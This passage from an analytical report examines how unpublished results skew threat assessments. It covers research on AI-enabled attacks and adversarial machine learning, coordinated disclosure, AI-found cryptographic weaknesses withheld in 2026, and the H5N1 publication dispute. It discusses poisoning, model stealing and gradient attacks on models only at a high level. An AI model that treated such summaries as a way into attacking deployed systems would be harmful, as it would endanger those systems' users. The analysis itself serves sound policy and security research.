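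### Research on attacks using AI

There is less evidence on how much has been published about attacks using AI, and some of it suggests a different balance. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have studied using AI to strengthen organisations' security for over two decades, and that much of the attention has gone to constructive uses like this. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) claims that most AI developers avoid offensive work altogether.

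That claim does not describe academic research on AI agents. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026) used searches run in June 2026 to collect 54 papers that each present and test a system in which a language model carries out attacks, so researchers are evidently willing to publish such work. But the collection excludes defensive systems by design, so it does not provide a ratio to compare with Zhang's.

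In *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI* (2025), Saskia Laura Schröer and 15 co-authors analysed 95 research papers, 38 briefings from practitioners' events such as the Black Hat security conference, a survey of 549 people with varied backgrounds, and the opinions of 12 experts. They applied the same criteria to all four kinds of source so that they could compare them. They report that earlier work had overlooked some of the harmful uses of AI they identified.

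The main contrast seems to have been between technical and non-technical sources. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025), which apparently describes the same study, reports that the uses of AI in the technical papers and the briefings could mostly be matched to steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. Non-technical papers mostly discussed cyber warfare, attacks on society, autonomous agents and attacks on privacy. An assessor who added the briefings to the technical papers would therefore still be reading mostly about how intrusions proceed, and could miss some of the wider harms.

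Unlike a count of papers, a survey can also show which threats people consider most serious. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes a study by Mirsky and colleagues, first released in 2021, that identified 33 offensive AI capabilities and surveyed experts from universities, industry and government. Respondents from universities and industry considered impersonation the biggest threat. Research has since covered several of the listed automation capabilities well, including choosing which machine to attack next.

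Conclusions in this area quickly become outdated. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* quotes an assessment, made before large language models, that AI was "not mature enough" for agents to attack without human supervision. In November 2025, an AI developer reported an intrusion in which AI did most of the work.

### Published attacks and real ones

A count of attack papers is a poor measure of the threat if real attackers don't use the methods in those papers. In July 2022, at a seminar on the security of machine learning, several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". They were contrasting them with the attackers in academic papers, who often compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's output, and computing one exactly requires access to the model's internals.

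In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs subtly altered to fool a model). They then obtained data from a security company whose AI model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

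This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages that made the model uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to make a phishing page look clearly safe, the sample would not have included it. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this, and answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

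Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Most of these 88 papers studied a model in isolation, whereas a real system has several layers of protection, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In Facebook's spam filter, for example, the first layers block high-volume attacks, including ones that query the system repeatedly to learn how it responds.

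Of the 88 papers, three gave a cost in dollars and none measured the attacker's labour. Researchers usually count an attack's queries to the model, but this can be a misleading measure of cost. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal paying for skilled labour might prefer the method that takes more queries and less time.

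*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions in academic work on six attacks with what 271 people who build AI systems said about their own projects. The attacks included poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and model stealing (copying a model by querying it). All six were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers could do more than is realistic. Typical poisoning studies, for instance, assume that the attacker can alter more of the training data than outsiders can usually reach. An attack that needs to alter 10% of the data will fail if outsiders can contribute only 1%.

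The survey mostly concerned access that companies give to outsiders, so it is less informative about employees or intruders who are already inside. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, which matters more now that so many AI products are chatbots anyone can query. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), attackers can compute as many gradients as they like. The assumption that attackers have full access is then accurate, though it is unrealistic for a bank's private fraud detector.

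More recent reviews suggest that the gap persists in several areas. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) assessed studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications, against eight practical criteria. Most studies addressed two to six. Only 15 tested whether an attack designed for one model also worked on another, which matters to an attacker who cannot see the target model.

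*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that gradient attacks on network intrusion detection systems are still impractical, because real attackers cannot see the model's internals and the systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. The paper's claim that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

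Published success rates may be inflated by the way attacks are tested. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on gradient-based attacks each showed the new attack beating earlier ones, but under different experimental conditions. The researchers describe these evaluations as over-optimistic and sometimes biased, and they built a common test to compare the attacks fairly. This bias adds to the one that arises when researchers publish only their successes.

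Research on attacks using AI also has problems with realism. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that current measures of AI's offensive capability overstate harm and credit the model with what its surrounding software contributes. Their evidence includes a study of an open-source system in which small language models work together through a shared memory. If they are right, an assessor could overestimate the harm implied by a successful test and still underestimate what an attacker could do with a cheap model and good supporting software.

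### The likely direction of the skew

Most of this evidence suggests that an assessor who relies on published papers will overrate attackers' chances against a deployed AI system. The papers describe more attacks than defences, many of the attacks assume unusual access, and companies rarely publish their own defences. The main evidence to the contrary is that some published defences do not work.

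The counts do not show how large the error is. A ratio of 1.24 does not mean that the threat estimate is 24% too high. In the invented example at the start, the number of successful attacks depended on whether defences stopped 95% or 99% of attempts, and an assessor cannot learn from paper counts which figure is closer to the truth.

For attacks using AI, none of these studies compares the numbers of attack and defence papers, so they don't show which kind is more common. Even a good count would give every paper the same weight. For example, publishing a withheld attack that would break a system used by millions of people would only raise Zhang's total from 644 to 645.

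## Disclosure rules in computer security and cryptography

Security researchers publish many of the attacks they find, usually after giving those responsible time to fix the flaw. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, keeps the public record a few months behind what researchers know. It works poorly for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, because replacing a weak method can take years. In 2026 two AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and, after consulting the US government, did not say which methods were weak.

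### How security came to publish attacks

The argument about publishing attacks is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs visited London for the Great Exhibition and opened two locks that the British public trusted. One, made by the Bramah company, had sat in a shop window since 1790 with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs took 51 hours over 16 days to open it. Critics said the publicity would help burglars. An 1853 treatise on locks, edited by Charles Tomlinson from Hobbs's material, argued that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", so secrecy would mostly keep honest customers ignorant. Whether this is true depends on the attack. Burglars probably knew the common tricks, but few can have known a method that took an expert 51 hours.

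Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on codes and kept it secret. When university researchers began publishing their own, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worried that foreign states would learn from it. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, but this never became a general rule. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a Xerox paper on new ciphers, a copy leaked and the activist John Gilmore posted it online.

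Keeping an attack secret can lead outsiders to misjudge which ciphers are secure. In 1974 the IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks later used for decades, knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. While the technique was secret, outsiders overrated other ciphers that it could break. Some also suspected that unexplained parts of DES hid a back door, but the designers had chosen those parts to resist the attack.

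Software security also began with private reporting. From 1988, CERT, a centre funded by the US government, passed reports of flaws to software makers and published little until a fix was ready. Some makers took years to produce one. In 1993 researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list that became the main place for full disclosure, the practice of publishing all the details of a flaw at once. Full disclosure let users protect themselves and forced makers to act, but attackers could read the details too.

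Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. The prospect of publication seems to speed up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

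### A coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone parked outside a house can watch the video from its doorbell camera. With a 90-day deadline, events might go like this.

| Day | What happens | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The researcher finds the flaw | The flaw, and any searches that found nothing |
| 0 | The researcher reports it privately to the maker | That anyone has made a report |
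| 1–20 | The maker reproduces the attack and judges how serious it is | The maker's judgement, and any dispute about it |
| 20–80 | The maker writes a fix and may warn other companies that use the same code | Who knows about the flaw, and whether attackers do |
| 80 | The maker releases the fix with a short notice | How the attack works, though experts can often tell by comparing the old and new software |
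| 110 | The researcher publishes the details | How many doorbells still lack the fix, and who exploited the flaw earlier |

The 30 days between the fix and the details follow Project Zero's practice and give owners time to install the update.

Most of the information withheld on day 0 is public by day 110, so an assessor can allow for the delay. If researchers report 100 flaws a month and publish each after 110 days, about 370 known flaws are missing from the public record at any time. The delay matters more when the rate of discovery is rising. If that rate doubles in a year, the number of flaws published each month will be about 19% below the number found.

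Some flaws never become public. A maker may fix one without mentioning it or pay the finder to stay silent, and governments keep some secret to use for spying. But finders can reveal that a flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced its flaw reports within a week of sending them, naming the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline, so an assessor can at least count these flaws.

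### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best-known evidence for delay is *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec. They had records of which program files appeared on 11 million computers between 2008 and 2012. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public, and checked when those files first appeared on any of the computers. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been using the flaw while it was still secret.

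They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously reported as being attacked before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, and 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

This is a good reason to have a fix ready before publishing, but the study does not show how much of the increase publication caused, because it has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Some of the factors are large because the starting numbers were tiny. For example, a flaw used against 3 computers before disclosure and 300,000 afterwards gives a 100,000-fold increase. The study also counts attacks, not damage. A few secret intrusions into a foreign ministry could do more harm than thousands of attempts against home computers, many of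 which already have the fix.

For a threat assessment, the 312 days matter as much as the increase, because an assessor relying on public sources would have missed every one of these attacks while the flaws were secret. The method also missed other attacks, since it could detect only those that left a program file behind and used flaws that eventually became public.

Delaying disclosure is most useful when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. Different AI systems repeatedly find some of the same flaws, which weakens the case for long delays in software, where makers can often produce a fix within weeks. In cryptography, a fix can take much longer.

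### HAWK: an attack published at once

HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had studied it for two years, but nobody had deployed it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found the attack while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and at a usage cost of about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

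Publishing the attack put almost nobody at risk, because no messages or payments depended on HAWK. Assessors learned which scheme had failed, by how much, which model had found the attack, and at what cost. This gave them unusually complete evidence of what AI could do. The next results concerned methods already in use, and the public learned much less about them.

### The rumours of November

In November OpenAI paused work on potential cryptographic breakthroughs. The Information reported the pause on 30 November, and three days later The New York Times reported that the NSA had requested it, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

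By then rumours had been spreading for days. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces them partly to vague social media posts by employees and to researchers who said they had seen the findings. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) also mentions a speculative story in *Nature* on 26 November and a cryptic post that pointed to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

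*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the website of the review group, CIRG, listed 21 cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, who wrote a post about the group, worked at Anthropic but said that CIRG was independent and that the post was not meant as a hint. One rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could expose data protected by RSA, a widely used encryption method. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase replied that no public information confirmed this. Knodel finds it somewhat ironic that a group formed to give measured advice set off speculation by announcing its existence.

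### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about the grid, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices. Both are post-quantum, meaning they should stay secure even against a large quantum computer.

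Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind of lattices that NIST's standards use. In the simplest case, its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of each structured part. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. If the running time were 2^n, the same change would square the number of steps. Making these parts larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

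The attack is far from practical for now because its constants are enormous. For the smallest versions of the standards, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. The best older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more parts of the same size, but the speed-up applies when the parts grow.

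CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. Anthropic found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

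### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about different findings. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, in a notice that described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Neither document named a weak algorithm.

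Many readers thought the two statements conflicted. Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) reported that the NSA disagreed with the government's reassurance. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the statements.

The two statements are compatible when read closely. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the full sentence, which calls the threat significant "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so it covers more than the discoveries. A threat can also be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA was addressing people whose secrets have to last for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a stolen message has to stay secret until 2045, an attack that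 first works in 2035 is a serious problem. Still, the statements differ in emphasis, and readers had no technical details to help them decide which to give more weight.

It was unclear which discoveries the agencies meant. Otto linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) were more careful, noting in *Feds* that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Three days later the laboratories confirmed that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. Knodel's assurance on 3 December that "we are largely fine" relied on CIRG's assessment of the lattice papers, so it provided little comfort about the withheld findings.

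In its own statement that day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organisations to replace older methods faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that this assessment appears to cover only the published lattice work.

### Filling the gap with guesses

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, describes how outsiders tried to work out what the companies had found. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods protecting web traffic, were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

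The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

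These clues point in a similar direction, but they are not independent. Schneier's source and Valsorda may both have been influenced by the same guidance or rumours. The guidance is also ambiguous. Matishak and Martin explain that it told operators to remove algorithms the government had not approved for its most sensitive systems, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. The guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which is some evidence that the NSA did not expect RSA of that size to fail soon.

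The guesses affected the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures. By Saturday afternoon it was more than 25% below Tuesday's close, according to The Rupture Brief.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines and did not name the algorithms.

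*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a coordinated effort by the laboratories and the administration to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reported on 6 December that the statement strongly suggested no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. This reading is reasonable but depends on trusting the companies' description of a result that only a small circle could check.

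Some support came from Britain's NCSC, which told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. However, the NCSC's support is not fully independent, because the NSA had briefed it.

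### The request to pause

The government seems to have gone further than asking companies to keep results private. Geo News reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, limits on customers' use of AI to find cryptographic weaknesses, and a "first look" for itself at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules.

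*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a separate account by Axios. Axios reported that the companies began telling the government in the summer that their models were progressing much faster than expected. It said they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Axios agreed that the government had asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company had complied.

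Withholding a result and pausing research affect threat assessments differently. If a company withholds a result from the public, the NSA can still use it to decide which systems to replace first. If the company pauses its research, neither the NSA nor the public learns anything, and a foreign laboratory may find the weakness first.

### The case for withholding

The maker of a doorbell camera can send out a fix, so it makes sense to publish a flaw soon afterwards. Nobody can send out a single fix for a cryptographic method used by millions of websites, bank cards and industrial machines. Anthropic and OpenAI, both well-funded technology companies, planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. If they had published a practical attack in December, most organisations would have been exposed for much longer than that.

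Even naming a weak cipher could help an attacker. In July 2008, Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and planned to withhold the details for a month while people installed the fix. Another researcher publicly guessed the essentials within two weeks. Knowing where to look had made the flaw much easier to find. A company that names a weak cipher gives the same kind of help to capable mathematicians and people with capable AI models.

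OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue", according to Geo News. Knodel argues more modestly that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, so that experts can check a result before the public has to react to it. The lattice papers show the value of waiting, because CIRG had two weeks to study them and published its assessment the day they were released.

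But while the companies delay disclosure, organisations do not know which systems to fix first, and Soghoian worries that a panicked, badly planned migration could itself take important systems down. Delay also cannot protect messages that were encrypted with the weak method if someone has already copied them.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually gives the maker a deadline to fix it, then publishes. The joint statement sets no date for publishing the methods or naming the algorithms. Under the reported "first look" rule, the NSA would see new findings before others. The NSA also breaks codes, so it could have a use for a weakness that others do not know about. The US government has an official process for weighing the benefits of keeping a flaw secret against those of disclosing it, but Soghoian argues that it leans towards secrecy.

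### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the case for withholding attack research but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure "essential" when a discovery could threaten deployed systems.

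The argument has two parts. First, cryptography becomes trusted by surviving attacks, so a cipher that few people have tried to break deserves little confidence. Second, mathematical discoveries do not stay within one country or a handful of companies, so stopping legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. That is a reason for some caution, but the argument does not depend on trusting the author.

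The first part is strong. HAWK survived two years of expert review, then fell to 60 hours of work by an AI model and one researcher, so it would be unwise to stop running such tests on ciphers that people already use. The second part depends on how far behind the competitors are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up most of that lead. If foreign laboratories are much further behind, or are not looking for these weaknesses, a pause allows more time to replace old systems.

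The companies quote Goldwasser in support of testing their models, but they are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, independent researchers who rely on the models will also find fewer weaknesses, and the public will have fewer results to compare with the companies' own.

### Why cryptographers want to know what resisted

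CIRG asked AI laboratories to report their failed attacks as well as their successes, including which systems had held up and how hard they had tried to break each one. It gave no explicit reason, but its own assessment suggests that it wanted the failures as evidence of security. It counted Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" that these lattices are secure.

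A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attackers tried harder. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a cipher has a weakness. If a month-long search would detect such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 17%. If a quick search would detect it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 47%. When a company reports "we found no attack" without describing its effort, readers cannot tell which figure is closer. If it reports only its successes, readers will overestimate how often its models succeed.

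This request conflicts with withholding findings. If a company announced which nine of the ten most widely used methods had resisted attack, everyone would know which one had not. The company could avoid this by sharing the full list privately with a group such as CIRG, but the group's members might then be unable to discuss what they had learned. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the withheld findings are already sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who talks risks losing access to further information.

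### What an outsider could infer on 6 December

By 6 December, an outside assessor could be fairly confident that AI models at two companies had found real weaknesses in cryptography in current use. Both companies said so, and American and British agencies supported them. The companies also decided to move their own systems years earlier than planned. Such a move is expensive, so the decision is further evidence that they took the findings seriously.

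The assessor could also narrow down the affected methods. The companies recommended switching to the post-quantum standards because they rest on different mathematics. Switching helps only if the weak methods are among those the new standards replace, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The evidence that P-256 specifically was affected was second-hand.

It was much harder to judge how serious the weaknesses were, because cryptographers may call a cipher broken when an attack is faster than it should be but still impossible in practice. If an attacker could perform a billion billion steps a second against a cipher that should take 2^128 steps to break, an attack that takes 2^120 steps would need about 42 billion years, and one that takes 2^80 steps would need two weeks. Both attacks exploit weaknesses in the mathematics, and someone could call even the second "no immediate threat"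 if it still needed a computer that nobody had built.

Outsiders also could not tell whether the two companies had found the same weakness. A third party might well find it too if they had, but there may be many more if they had found different ones. The NSA or a foreign agency might also have known about any such weakness for years, as IBM and the NSA once knew about differential cryptanalysis.

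Anyone relying only on published results at the start of December would have ranked the threats in the wrong order. The new post-quantum standards had just lost some of their theoretical support, and experts were correctly pointing out that the lattice papers did not affect RSA. That person might reasonably have advised waiting before replacing the old methods. The government and the companies knew about the unpublished weaknesses and wanted everyone to replace the old methods faster.

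## Withheld results in biology and AI-related biological risk

Biologists have a strong reason to withhold a way to make a virus more dangerous, because a fix may never arrive. A published attack on a weak cipher stops mattering once organisations replace the cipher, which they can do in a few years, but nobody can replace the human immune system. The results that an assessor of biological risk most needs are therefore the most likely to be missing.

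### Why biologists withhold more

The closest equivalent in biology to a software update is a vaccine or drug, which researchers have to develop and test before anyone can manufacture and distribute it. The first COVID-19 vaccines to pass large trials reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and no earlier vaccine had come close to that speed. Even a good vaccine protects only the people who receive it, and a published method for making the pathogen still works.

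Biological information can also become more dangerous with age. *Bioinfohazards* (2019), a forum post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, gives the example of smallpox. Scientists put the smallpox genome online when nobody could build a virus from a written sequence, but DNA synthesis has since become cheap. By contrast, most software flaws from the same period are harmless now because hardly anyone still runs the software.

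A published method can cause harm even if no reader intends it, because other laboratories may repeat the work and have an accident. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* mentions three laboratories where incidents in 2003 and 2004 infected six people with the original SARS virus.

Biology also has a strong tradition of openness. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite a US policy from 1985 that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. They add that funders increasingly require researchers to share data, and that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers. Most biology research is therefore public, and the withheld results are probably concentrated among the most dangerous ones. Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous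 result, though no one knows how often this has happened.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By early 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal (53%). The true fatality rate may be lower because people with mild infections may never be tested. The virus did not spread reliably from person to person, so people assessing pandemic risk wanted to know whether it could start to.

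In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that a modified H5N1 virus had become contagious between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. A different experiment by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had pointed to the same general conclusion. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government had helped fund the work.

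The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, although Crawford and colleagues describe its recommendation as a ban by the American and Dutch governments. The Dutch government did require Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing.

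The US government hoped to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but had no system for doing so. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February participants at a WHO meeting, mostly flu experts, concluded that nobody could set up restricted sharing quickly enough to be useful. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

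The board met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, and both papers included the methods and the mutations.

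Fouchier's revision also made the result less frightening. Early coverage had suggested that the virus was both airborne and highly lethal, but the published paper reported that none of the ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air had died. It killed ferrets only when researchers gave them a large dose directly. For several months, people had argued about the danger of a paper that few of them could read, and many had overestimated it. Seven years later, Crawford and colleagues still described a bird flu "that was airborne and killed ferrets".

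An assessor reading the redacted version would have learned that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals, but not how many changes that took. The number matters for judging how likely the virus is to evolve that ability naturally. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one.

The argument continued after the papers were published. Opponents thought the scientists were creating the risk they claimed to study, and that the published sequences would make a dangerous strain much easier to produce. Supporters replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe a dilemma in which disclosure helps people who would misuse the virus, while secrecy makes it harder to detect a natural pandemic strain. The 12–6 vote shows that experts who have read the same complete paper can disagree about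 the threat.

### US rules in late 2026

The rules that followed the H5N1 dispute have been replaced several times. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, contains the current ones. It mainly controls which research the government will fund.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
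| Research that could turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent board's review finds that it is not |
| Research involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after a risk assessment |

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The new US policy calls it dangerous if it could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as making the pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Earlier US policies relied more on lists of particular pathogens and experiments. The new definition covers more research but is harder to apply. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague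 wording will cause confusion.

Several parts of the policy are not yet in place. Funding agencies had until 18 October to set up the independent board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remains in force until the guidance and the review system exist.

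The policy barely covers publication. Journals "could consider" reviewing sensitive manuscripts more strictly, and researchers may have to warn a journal before submitting one. The policy will affect the public record mainly by stopping experiments before there are results to publish. Some researchers may also avoid work that is probably allowed, because an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. ASM, a society of microbiologists, warned that the policy would impede responses to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

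Some information will reach the government but not the public. Institutions that receive federal money must report gain-of-function work that other funders pay for, and the government will treat these reports as proprietary. But the independent board must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. If that report includes the number of projects reviewed and rejected, outsiders will at least be able to count some of the research that did not happen.

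The rules exempt purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern. A federally funded team may use AI to design a new biological agent, but the rules apply once its proposal includes plans to make it. The U.S. government has said only that it will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

### The costs of secrecy

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Lewis and colleagues accept that such hazards exist but argue that withholding information can also do harm, including to the people who assess threats.

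In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, called type H, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed to this because there was no antitoxin. But withholding the sequence also limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first papers had claimed and that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Until then, anyone relying on the published papers would have overestimated the threat.

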